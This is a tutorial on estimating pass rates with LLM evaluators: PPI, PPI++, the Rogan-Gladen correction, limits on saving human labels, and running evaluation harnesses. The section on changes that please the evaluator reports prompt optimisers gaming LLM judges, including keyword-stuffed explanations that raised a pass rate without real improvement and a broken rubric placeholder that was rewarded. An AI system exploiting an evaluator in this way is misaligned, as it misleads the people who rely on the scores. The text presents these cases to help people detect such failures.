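
PPI estimate = raw rate on all outputs + (human pass rate − evaluator's pass rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the head of support labels 200 summaries drawn at random from production. She passes 188 of them (94%). The evaluator passes 171 (85.5%), including 169 that she also passes. Its pass rate is 8.5 points too low on this sample, so PPI adds 8.5 points to its 86.5% pass rate on the 2,000 summaries, giving an estimate of 95%.

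PPI can do worse than simply using the human labels, because a poor evaluator adds more noise than information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by letting the data decide how much weight the evaluator gets:

PPI++ estimate = human pass rate on the labelled sample + λ × (raw rate on all outputs − evaluator's pass rate on the labelled sample)

In the example, the evaluator passes 86.5% of all the summaries but only 85.5% of the labelled ones. This suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than average, so the human pass rate of 94% may be a little low. The weight λ sets how much of the one-point difference to add to the human pass rate. At λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how strongly the evaluator's verdicts correlate with the human ones and on how many outputs have labels. Here it is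 about 0.30, which gives an estimate of 94.3%. The weight is low because, at this pass rate, most of the evaluator's "fail" verdicts are false alarms. With enough data, PPI++ should be at least as precise as PPI or the human labels alone.

### Which method is more precise

When the labelled outputs are a random sample of those being scored, PPI++ wins. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the evaluator is perfect. They also prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method of this general kind can be. For a random sample of 200 labels, a true pass rate of 95% and the ticket evaluator's recalls, the approximate margins are:

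| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.4 points |
| PPI | ±4.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse because it uses the labels only to learn the two recalls. It ignores the fact that the head of support passed 94% of a random sample, which is good evidence about the pass rate in its own right. (At this pass rate, that evidence alone would give a margin of 3.0 points.)

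The gap grows as evaluators get worse. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 41 to 49 labels per pair. Their evaluators, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values of only 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, and those from the Rogan-Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly the whole scale. Lee and colleagues got much narrower intervals using votes from the same website. Their six models differed far more in quality, which probably made people's votes easier to predict.

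Newer methods try to produce more accurate estimates from a small number of labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the evaluator's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the labelled data. This can introduce a small bias but reduces noise. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than the best alternative when it also grouped outputs by the evaluator's confidence. For most teams, these gains matter less than choosing a method whose assumptions fit their labels.

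### What each method assumes

PPI and PPI++ need labels from outputs like the ones being scored. The ticket team's test set badly violates this condition because the team filled it with failures. The head of support passed 60% of the test summaries and the evaluator passed 62%, so the evaluator looks 2 points too lenient on this set. PPI would subtract those 2 points from the raw rate and give 84.5%, which is further from the true 95% than the raw rate was. PPI++ with a λ between 0 and 1 would give an estimate between 60% and 84.5%.

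The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 95%, since the recalls don't depend on how many passes and failures the team collected. Statisticians call this situation label shift, meaning that the proportions of passes and failures change but the outputs within each group stay the same. Lee and colleagues simulated it by holding the true rate at 50% and varying the pass rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Their correction stayed unbiased, but PPI was biased. With the recalls they used, PPI would estimate 40% on average from a labelled set with a 25% pass rate.

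The correction relies on a different assumption, that the recalls measured on the labelled set also hold for the outputs being scored. Using test failures from a weaker model may break this assumption, but this has little effect on the estimate here. If the evaluator catches only 60% of production failures, the raw rate will be 87.5% and the corrected rate 96.4%, which is 1.4 points too high. An error in the pass recall would affect the estimate more. If the evaluator passes 93% of faithful production summaries rather than 90%, the corrected rate will be 99.1%, and the team will believe that its summariser almost never fails.

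A team can sometimes still use PPI by weighting the labelled summaries. If it knows that it chose flagged summaries five times as often as others, it can give each flagged one a fifth of the weight. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced PPI, tests a weighted version on census data, with labelled and unlabelled groups that deliberately differ in their mix of men and women. The weighted method still gave a correct interval, and it needed 177 labels to reach a conclusion that took 282 without predictions. Weighting can't make a weaker model's summaries represent production summaries, though, so the ticket team would have to leave those out.

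A team with a random sample of labelled production outputs should use PPI++. If a team's labels over-represent failures, it should use the Rogan-Gladen correction and collect a random sample when it can.

### Comparing two systems with one set of recalls

Because labelling is expensive, a team may measure the evaluator's recalls once and reuse them for every later version of its system. If two versions do have the same recalls, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by J, which undoes the shrinkage that Collot and colleagues describe. Dividing by a positive J can't change which version is ahead, so if the raw comparison favours the wrong version, a shared correction enlarges that version's apparent lead. The correction changed rankings in the Chatbot Arena test only because each model had its own recalls.

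Suppose the ticket team tries a new prompt that makes summaries plainer but no more faithful. Plainer summaries are easier to check, so the evaluator now passes 93% of the faithful ones, up from 90%. The true pass rate is 95% for both versions, yet the raw rate rises from 86.5% to 89.4%. Correcting both rates with the old recalls increases this false gain from 2.9 points to 4.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem in simulations where one system was truly 5 points better. When J differed between the two systems by only 0.05, the intervals from the shared correction missed the true difference too often at moderate values of J, and more often as J fell. Fiedler then fixed J at 0.3 for one system and raised it for the other. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw comparison. PPI++, with separate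 labels for each system, stayed close to the intended 95% coverage throughout.

The same thing happened with real models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The evaluator, Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct choice. The true verdicts came from the answer key. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 percentage points for Gemma 3.

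The evaluator was much worse at judging Gemma 3. It accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and J was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3. Some of this may not be the evaluator's fault, since a model can reach the right answer through poor reasoning. These were the estimates of Gemma 3's lead:

| Method | Labels | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | None | −11.5 points | −16.5 to −6.3 |
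| Rogan-Gladen, shared recalls | Qwen only | −21.8 points | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate recalls | Both models | −6.6 points | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++ | Both models, same total as for shared recalls | +13.7 points | +4.2 to +22.4 |
| PPI++ | Both models, twice as many | +13.3 points | +8.2 to +18.5 |

As the arithmetic predicts, the shared correction divided the raw difference of −11.5 points by Qwen's J of 0.53 and gave an estimate that the better model was about 22 points worse. It also made this wrong result look certain. Measuring the recalls separately removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. Only PPI++ got the direction right, though it exaggerated the better model's lead. When an evaluator is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3 may have done unusually well on those. A second evaluator, Mistral Large, produced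 the same pattern, with a shared-recall estimate of −33.0 points.

Biology was the worst of the subjects Fiedler tried, but checking J for each model would have revealed the problem. Mathematics is more worrying because that check showed no clear difference. Gemma 4 31B's J was 0.64 on Gemma 3's outputs and 0.67 on Qwen's, and the interval for the gap included zero. The models were nearly tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it behind by 5.7 points, with an interval from −10.6 to −1.0.

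A check for equal recalls can easily miss a gap that matters. The team would need about 1,350 labelled faithful summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the ticket evaluator's change in pass recall from 90% to 93%. Finding no difference with 100 or 200 labels is weak evidence that the recalls are equal.

The evaluator's error rates may also differ between prompts given to the same models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and tested whether various follow-up prompts led them to make things up. The automatic scorer had a good overall F1 of 0.92, but it wrongly flagged between 3% and 33% of acceptable responses, depending on the prompt. There were few examples per prompt, so part of that spread could be chance. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed that expressing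 confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of invented claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. Labels from a separate rater, another LLM, showed a rise of only 2.3 points, which could have been zero. Those labels may be wrong too, but the disagreement is enough to put the 9.3 points in doubt.

Crayton also tried correcting a different comparison with separate recalls for each prompt, measured on 48 responses apiece. This gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the matched cases directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. For an important decision between two prompts, the ticket team should likewise have the head of support label both versions' summaries of a random set of tickets, and estimate the difference from those labels. Using the same tickets for both versions also stops a run of easy tickets from favouring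 one of them.

### What to report

A pass rate from an evaluator means little without the information needed to interpret it. Fiedler offers a checklist for such reports, and most of it fits in a short table. For the ticket team, it would look like this:

| Item | Ticket team's report |
|---|---|
| What the score estimates | The share of production summaries that the head of support would pass as faithful |
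| Raw pass rate | 86.5% of 2,000 summaries |
| Corrected pass rate | 95%, with a 95% interval from 88% to 100% |
| Method | Rogan-Gladen correction; the interval covers chance in both the production sample and the test set |
| Pass recall | 90% (108 of 120), interval 83% to 94% |
| Fail recall | 80% (64 of 80), interval 70% to 87% |
| Youden's J | 0.70, interval about 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Labels | 200 summaries kept out of prompt revision, with extra failures, some from a weaker model; one labeller |
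| Main assumption | The evaluator's recalls are the same on production summaries as on the test set |

The raw rate belongs in the report even when the corrected rate is the main result, because it lets readers see how much the results depend on the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this well. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism. It gives the evaluator's two recalls (87.1% and 96.8%), shows the raw and corrected rates side by side, and notes that the conclusions are the same with either.

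A report that compares two systems should also state whether they shared one set of recalls and, if so, why that is reasonable, because most readers won't know to ask. It should give J for each system, and the gap between the systems with its interval. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), which uses an LLM's verdicts to compare two models, states the condition that the evaluator must be equally accurate on both models' outputs.

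If these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the method that gives the best number. The ticket team could report that the evaluator's pass rate was 2.9 points higher with the plainer prompt, but not that the summaries had become more faithful until the head of support had labelled some of them.

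## When human labels alone give a better estimate

The ticket team used 200 human labels to measure its evaluator's errors. The head of support could instead have labelled 200 random production summaries and reported the share she passed. At a true pass rate of 95%, this method is more than twice as precise and needs no evaluator.

### Two ways to spend 200 labels

The 95% margin for a pass rate t estimated from m random human labels is ±1.96 × √[t(1 − t)/m]. With t = 0.95 and m = 200, the margin is 3.0 points, compared with 7.6 for the corrected evaluator. The test set's extra failures explain only a little of the gap, because the corrected evaluator's margin would still be 6.4 points with 200 random labels. Reducing it to 3.0 points would take about 800 labels, even if the evaluator graded an unlimited number of summaries.

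Human labels alone give a precise estimate here because nearly all of them are passes, so the share of passes varies little from one sample to the next. The correction depends mainly on the evaluator's pass recall. The evaluator wrongly fails 10% of good summaries, and that rate is harder to estimate precisely than a 5% failure rate.

The team doesn't have to choose between the methods if its labels are a random sample, because PPI++ combines them. The table compares all three, using 200 randomly chosen summaries with human labels and 2,000 others that only the evaluator has graded. The last column gives the number of human labels the team would need to match PPI++'s precision without the evaluator.

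| True pass rate | Human labels only | Corrected evaluator | PPI++ | Human labels that PPI++ is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±6.8 points | ±7.4 points | ±5.0 points | 370 |
| 80% | ±5.5 points | ±6.9 points | ±4.3 points | 330 |
| 95% | ±3.0 points | ±6.4 points | ±2.7 points | 240 |

At a 95% pass rate, the evaluator's 2,000 verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 40 extra human labels, which would take the head of support 40 minutes. Chen and colleagues show that, with large samples, PPI++ is equivalent to replacing each verdict with the human pass rate for outputs that got that verdict, then averaging. The gain is small here because a "fail" verdict leaves a lot of doubt. About 99% of the summaries that the evaluator passes are faithful, but so are 70% of those it fails. Knowing the verdicts therefore removes only a fifth of the variance in the human labels.

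PPI++ can also do slightly worse than human labels alone when there are few of them. It uses those labels to estimate how much weight to give the evaluator, and a badly estimated weight adds noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ does better than human labels alone only if the correlation between the evaluator's scores and people's is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20.

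The exact formula for pass-or-fail verdicts is more complicated, but with 200 labels, the ticket evaluator's correlation of about 0.45 should be more than enough to improve on human labels alone. With only 20 labels, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains no failures. PPI++ would then give the evaluator no weight and estimate a pass rate of 100%, the same as the estimate from human labels alone. Mani and colleagues also found that PPI++ intervals tend to be too narrow when the same labels determine both the weight and the estimate. A team can avoid this by splitting its labels in half, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the two results.

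### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected evaluator beats human labels alone. They assume that both methods get the same large number of random labels and that the evaluator can grade unlimited outputs. If both recalls equal q, the evaluator wins when the true pass rate lies within this distance of 50%:

√[1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)]

When q is below about 0.854, the expression under the root is negative, so human labels win at every pass rate. Above that, the range widens quickly:

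| Both recalls | True pass rates at which the corrected evaluator wins |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

A system good enough to release is likely to have a high true pass rate, where the requirement on recall is strictest. At a true pass rate of 95%, both recalls would have to be about 96%. The ticket evaluator's recalls are 90% and 80%. Under the condition for unequal recalls, its estimate is as good as the one from human labels alone at a true pass rate of 57%, and worse at any other rate.

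Lee and colleagues measured the recalls of seven models as evaluators on Chatbot Arena votes, using comparisons between Alpaca-13B, an early open model, and various opponents. None would have given a better estimate than human labels alone at any win rate, though the stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. Votes on chatbot answers partly reflect taste, which limits how well any evaluator can predict them.

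AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences, gave a different result. When the researchers used it to study GPT-4's win rate, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to give a better estimate than human labels alone over some range of true win rates, although it is a smaller and older model than Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the difference to the task, since the same evaluator can have higher recalls when the better answer is easier to recognise. GPT-4.1-mini would improve the estimate for GPT-4 only if GPT-4's true win rate is in that range.

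### The limit on saving labels

A better statistical method can't remove this limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a bound for every method that gives unbiased estimates from a random sample of human labels and any number of evaluator verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and people's, the evaluator can multiply the value of the human labels by at most:

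1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

For the ticket evaluator at a 95% pass rate, ρ² is about 0.20 and the limit is 1.25. However many summaries the evaluator grades, combining its grades with 200 human labels can't give a more precise estimate than 250 human labels alone.

Their main theorem concerns evaluators that are no more accurate than the system under test. It assumes that the evaluator agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, and that this share is no higher than the share of outputs that people pass. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the evaluator can at most double the value of the labels. The ticket evaluator meets the assumption, because it would agree with the head of support on 89.5% of production summaries and she would pass 95%.

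An evaluator that just meets the assumption shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, and the evaluator catches all 50 but also raises 50 false alarms, so it is right 95% of the time. All of its "pass" verdicts are correct, but only half of its "fail" verdicts are, and only human labels can show how many of the 100 flagged summaries are unfaithful. The variance that remains once the verdicts are known is a little over half of the original, so the human labels are worth 1.9 times as many labels used without the evaluator. The factor approaches 2 as failures become rarer. An evaluator with the same accuracy that also missed some failures would help less.

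High agreement doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a program passes a random 95% of summaries without reading them. It would agree with the head of support 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the real evaluator does, and its pass rate would be correct on average. But its verdicts would contain no information about which summaries are faithful, so they couldn't replace any human labels.

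The bound by Dorner and colleagues also explains the range found by Lee and colleagues. Algebra shows that the corrected evaluator gives a better estimate than human labels alone exactly when ρ² is above one half. So if an evaluator is no more accurate than the system it grades, and the human labels are a random sample, the corrected estimate can't be better than one from those labels alone.

A more accurate evaluator can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 4, and if it makes a fifth as many, the limit rises to 10. This is possible when grading is much easier than the task, as it may be when the evaluator can check an answer against a source. But as the system improves, the evaluator has to improve too to keep the same limit. To cut its labels by 90%, the ticket team would need an evaluator that was wrong on no more than 1% of summaries, and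 the current one is wrong on 10.5%. The theorem also applies to human graders. With the recalls measured earlier, the experienced support agent would agree with the head of support on about 86% of production summaries, so adding the agent's verdicts couldn't more than double the value of the head of support's labels either.

### What happened on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which real evaluators could reduce the number of human labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They used one model's answers as the answer key for another model and compared the resulting marks with the true ones. The factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B, and many of the factors were much lower. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the evaluator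 and experts' votes as the truth, a few factors came close to 2.

These models are old, and a current evaluator would do better on the same answers. But the theorem doesn't depend on the models' age, so a team using a 2026 model to grade another 2026 model still has to ask which of the two makes fewer mistakes.

The evaluator's probabilities contain more information than its verdicts. When the researchers used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, the saving increased for every model they graded. The saving slightly exceeded a factor of 2 for Llama 3 70B, but did not exceed 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. The researchers also proved a similar limit for PPI++ when it uses probabilities.

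The theorem assumes that the team labels outputs at random, so a team can avoid it by choosing which outputs to label. The ticket team could have the head of support label 80 of the summaries that the evaluator failed and 120 of those it passed. It would then calculate her pass rate in each group and average the two rates, weighted by each group's share of production. With 2,000 summaries graded by the evaluator, the margin at a true pass rate of 95% would be about 2.2 points, the same as with 380 random labels. This works because the summaries that the evaluator failed are the uncertain ones. But the margin is rough, because she would fail only one or two of the 120 passed summaries on average.

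### Where an evaluator still saves work

These results weaken the argument that an evaluator makes human labels unnecessary. If the ticket team needs one precise pass rate, such as for a contract, the head of support should label a random sample, and the evaluator will save her less than an hour.

The head of support will still find failures much faster among flagged summaries than in a random sample, as when the team was collecting labels. However, flagged summaries don't measure how often the system fails.

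Evaluators also help when a team has many versions to compare. Suppose a new prompt lowers the true pass rate from 95% to 90%. With 200 human labels for each version, the team would have about a 48% chance of detecting the drop. With 2,000 evaluator verdicts for each, it would have about an 87% chance, even though the evaluator's errors make the measured drop smaller than the true one.

The evaluator's advantage here depends on its recalls being the same for both versions. The theorem doesn't rule out this advantage, because it covers only methods that are unbiased without that assumption. Dorner and colleagues give one example where the assumption holds and one where it fails. An artificial evaluator that knew the right answer to only 60% of MMLU questions, and picked a wrong answer at random for the rest, still ranked models almost perfectly because its errors didn't depend on which model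 it was grading. GPT-4 got 84% of the questions right but badly misranked a series of artificial models, each made by correcting more of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers. Whenever GPT-4 had made the same mistake as Claude, correcting the answer made the better model look worse.

When the team monitors production, it can reuse the same labels. To track the pass rate with human labels alone, the head of support would have to label another 200 summaries every week. With the evaluator, the team needs to measure the recalls only once if they stay the same, and the correction allows for a changing pass rate. The corrected rate for any one week would still have a margin of 7.6 points, but most of that uncertainty comes from the measured pass recall, which affects every week alike and largely cancels when the team compares two weeks. If the evaluator grades 2,000 summaries a week, the margin on a small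 change from one week to the next is about 3.0 points, compared with 4.3 points for 200 new human labels a week.

Lee and colleagues warn that the recalls can shift if the outputs change in length or style. They suggest measuring recalls separately for groups such as short and long outputs, which means labelling data for each group. Fiedler similarly says that a team comparing systems has to label some outputs from each one to find out whether the same recalls can be used for all of them, which reduces the amount of labelling saved.

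## Running the evaluator on every change and keeping it accurate

To compare versions of its summariser after every change, the ticket team builds an evaluation harness around its evaluator.

### The evaluation harness

A configuration is a particular combination of prompt, model and settings. The team tests each new configuration in the same way:

1. Keep a fixed set of 200 tickets.
2. After each change, run the new configuration on those tickets and save its summaries.
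3. Check the summaries with ordinary code, then run one evaluator per criterion, all at the same time.
4. Add one row of results to a table.
5. Open the failures and read them, starting with tickets whose summaries used to pass.

*An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, also by Yan, recommends scoring a simple first prompt as a baseline and then evaluating every change, however small. A good experiment also defines beforehand which result would confirm the team's idea and which would refute it. The ticket team's table might look like this after two changes:

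| Configuration | Faithful | Mentions next step | Polite | Within word limit | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 173 of 200 | 181 | 196 | 199 | 153 |
| New prompt | 178 of 200 | 183 | 195 | 200 | 159 |
| New prompt, cheaper model | 169 of 200 | 176 | 194 | 200 | 144 |

With the new prompt, 11 tickets went from fail to pass and six from pass to fail, a net gain of five faithful summaries. Two equally good prompts would split 17 changes at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence that the new prompt is better. The team can learn much more by reading the 17 summaries, which takes less than 20 minutes. They might find, for example, that four of the six new failures come from tickets with several agents, which would show them what to fix next.

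Each step can save time. With a fixed set of tickets, nobody has to collect new inputs. If the harness reads the summariser's output directly, nobody has to copy files. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* describes someone moving from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 by changing one line, starting the program and going to lunch while it runs. If the results have one row per configuration, product managers can paste them into a spreadsheet and colour the cells that got worse.

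Running the evaluators in parallel saves the most time. The three criteria that need an LLM require 600 verdicts. At ten seconds each, they would take 100 minutes one after another, but two minutes if the model's provider allows 50 calls at once. At the prices given earlier, 600 verdicts cost less than $1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $11 with Claude Opus 4.8.

The code checks come first because they cost almost nothing to run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running programs that automatically rewrote prompts for contract review and similar work. In one cycle, running 100 test cases used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing the failures, writing a change and reviewing it used about 15,000. If the code checks show that a new prompt makes a quarter of the summaries too long, the ticket team can stop before asking the LLM evaluator for any verdicts.

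Some evaluators don't need to run on every change. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar weigh an evaluator's cost against how often it still finds failures and how much harm those failures would do. They would run a cheap code check every time. They might run a small model every night if it still catches errors, and an expensive evaluator every two weeks if every output passes it. If a failure would be serious, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information, they would run even the expensive evaluator before every release.

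They also add confirmed failures from production to the fixed set, so that they notice if an old problem returns. This makes the set harder than ordinary traffic, so its pass rate no longer estimates the pass rate in production. After adding tickets, the team has to run the current configuration again, because scores from the old and new sets aren't comparable.

### How many outputs to evaluate

Suppose a product can ship only if fewer than 5% of its outputs are defective. In Yan's example, a team evaluates 200 outputs and finds defects in 3% of them. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200), or 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 0.6% to 5.4%, and the team can't conclude that it is below 5%. If the team finds the same 3% in 400 outputs, the margin is 1.7 points and the upper end is 4.7%, which meets the requirement.

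When defects are rare, this simple formula gives an upper end that is slightly too low. Wilson's method, which the ticket team used for its recalls, gives an upper end of 5.2% for 12 defects in 400 outputs and 4.9% for 15 in 500. A team close to its limit should therefore evaluate 500 outputs.

Both calculations assume an evaluator without errors. If an evaluator raises no false alarms but misses 40% of defects, a measured rate of 3% means a true rate of 5%, and running it on more outputs won't reveal the difference. The ticket team's evaluator wrongly fails one faithful summary in ten, so it would report about 12% defects for a summariser whose true rate is 3%. Correcting for the evaluator's errors brings the estimate back to 3%, but with a margin of almost 9 points on 400 outputs. If the team has to prove a rate below 5%, the head of support should label 500 random summaries, which takes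 a little over eight hours.

### When changes start to please the evaluator

A configuration's score can rise because its outputs are better or because the evaluator makes more mistakes in its favour. A team that always keeps the highest-scoring configuration selects for both.

Suppose a new prompt makes the summariser write short, confident sentences. The evaluator now passes 94% of faithful summaries instead of 90%. But confidently stated errors are harder to detect, so it also passes 60% of unfaithful summaries instead of 20%. If the true pass rate falls from 95% to 92%, the raw pass rate still rises from 86.5% to 91.3%. The team adopts the worse prompt and bases its next changes on it. Testing more tickets would only make the false improvement look more certain.

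An automatic optimiser can find such weaknesses quickly. Wahi used one to improve an agent that looked for contract clauses violating company policy. An LLM evaluator compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers, and was more likely to pass explanations containing certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding the violating clauses.

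Mistakes elsewhere in the harness can mislead an optimiser too. A wrong label led one of Wahi's optimisers to delete correct tax rules from an agent's prompt. In an early prototype, an optimiser replaced an evaluator's whole rubric with a placeholder. The program could no longer read the evaluator's answers, so it recorded each one as a 3 out of 5. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original evaluator's scores, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the program adopted the broken prompt. These field reports come from small test sets and a single family of models, and they don't show how often such failures occur.

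Hiding some inputs from the optimiser helps with only part of this. On Wahi's largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimiser could learn from and by 10.5 points on the 19 it couldn't. That is only mildly reassuring, because 10.5 points is just two cases. Hidden cases also would not have exposed the keyword trick, which works on any contract, so the same evaluator would reward it there too.

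A different evaluator might expose it. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested whether gains with one evaluator carry over to another. Four models answered questions from Swiss law exams. An optimiser rewrote each model's prompt over six rounds, using feedback from either a lenient evaluator (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Both evaluators then scored the results on 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100:

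| Model answering | Optimised for lenient, scored by lenient | Optimised for lenient, scored by strict | Optimised for strict, scored by strict | Optimised for strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Every gain carried over at least partly to the other evaluator, so the optimiser wasn't just exploiting one evaluator's quirks. The prompts optimised for the strict evaluator always gained less when the lenient one scored them. Surprisingly, for three of the four models, the strict evaluator gave higher scores to the prompts optimised for the lenient one than to those optimised for itself.

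The prompts suggest a reason. The strict evaluator mostly criticised things an answer shouldn't have included, which the optimiser turned into narrow prohibitions. For example, one prompt warned against moving from a particular article of the criminal code to two others. The lenient evaluator more often pointed out what was missing, which led to general advice such as working out the type of question before choosing a structure.

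Elganayni and colleagues have too little evidence for their broad conclusion that teams should optimise with lenient evaluators. They compared only two evaluators, which differ in much more than strictness, and ran the optimisation once per combination. They also had no human scores. They read the ten answers whose scores had risen most and found them better argued, but all ten were also longer, and two LLMs could both favour longer answers. A second evaluator is a cheap extra check, but it can't replace people.

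Choosing among several versions of the same output is harder still. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model convert pictures of tables into web code and revise each result seven times in response to an evaluator's criticism. A program measured each version's accuracy from 0 to 1 against the known correct code. Compared with keeping the first version, keeping the one the evaluator scored highest (the earliest, if several tied) lowered average accuracy by 0.006 on one dataset and raised it by 0.007 on another. Always choosing the most accurate version would have raised it by 0.019 and 0.026. The evaluator often gave different versions the same score. It was a small model, but using either of two stronger models to choose also failed to beat keeping the first version on a sample of 75 tables.

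### Checking the winner with people

Before the ticket team adopts a configuration that has won many rounds, the head of support should label a sample of summaries from both the old and new configurations. The summaries should cover new, randomly chosen tickets, because the team has already adapted its prompts to the fixed set. She should label them in mixed order, without knowing which configuration produced each one or what the evaluator decided.

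With 100 tickets, this requires 200 labels and about three hours and twenty minutes. The comparison would detect a fall in the true pass rate from 95% to 80% about nine times in ten, but a fall to 90% only about a quarter of the time.

The same labels can reveal a blind spot more directly. Normally, about 1% of the summaries that the evaluator passes are unfaithful, but in the example of the short, confident sentences, the share would be about 5%. If the head of support rejects five of the 91 new summaries that the evaluator passed, instead of the expected one or so, the evaluator is almost certainly passing a larger share of unfaithful summaries from this configuration than it normally does. The team should then add those failures to its development set and revise the evaluator before using it to choose again.

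### A schedule for new labels

An evaluator can be useless for a long time without anyone noticing. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a set of evaluators at Meta that graded conversations between customers and businesses' AI agents. The evaluators had been in production for more than a year before anyone compared their verdicts on live traffic with audited human labels. They were no better than guessing at judging whether a conversation had failed because of the agent's own limits (Youden's J was −0.022), although the measures for each individual part had looked acceptable. J rose to 0.55 over later audits, but the company changed its guidelines, evaluators and reviewer training during that time, so we can't tell which change helped most.

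Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing at least 100 fresh outputs every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones each week in between. New products need more frequent reviews, and any team should do an extra one after an incident or a rise in complaints. The ticket team adapts this advice:

| When | What the head of support labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 25 random production summaries | Estimate the true pass rate and the evaluator's recalls |
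| Every week | 15 summaries that look suspicious | Find failures, especially new kinds |
| After a major change to the summariser | About 200 fresh summaries, with extra failures | Measure the recalls on the new outputs |
| After a change to the evaluator's model or prompt | Nothing new at first, because the existing test set can be run again | Measure the new evaluator's recalls |
| After a change of policy | All labelled summaries that the new rule affects | Bring the labels up to date, then test the evaluator again |

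The weekly labelling takes about 40 minutes. Suspicious summaries might come from complaints, unusually long tickets or the evaluator's "fail" verdicts. Luo and Gao would also remeasure the error rates when the mix of traffic changes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* includes a flowchart in which a team collects new data for its expert at regular intervals and after any important change.

The team has to keep the random and suspicious summaries apart when it calculates error rates. Suppose that over a month the head of support labels 100 random summaries and 100 that the evaluator failed. On average, the results would be:

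| | Random | Failed by the evaluator | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries | 5 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 35 of 200 |
| Fail recall | 80% | 100% | 97% |
| Pass recall | 90% | 0% | 52% |

The evaluator caught every failure in the second column because the team chose only summaries that it had failed. Combining the columns therefore makes the evaluator look nearly perfect at catching failures and very poor at passing good summaries. It also makes the summariser's failure rate look more than three times as high as it is. Complaints cause a different bias, since customers report only the problems they notice. The random sample avoids these biases but collects failures slowly. At five a month, the team would need 16 months to gather 80, so its estimate of fail recall will stay rough between full tests.

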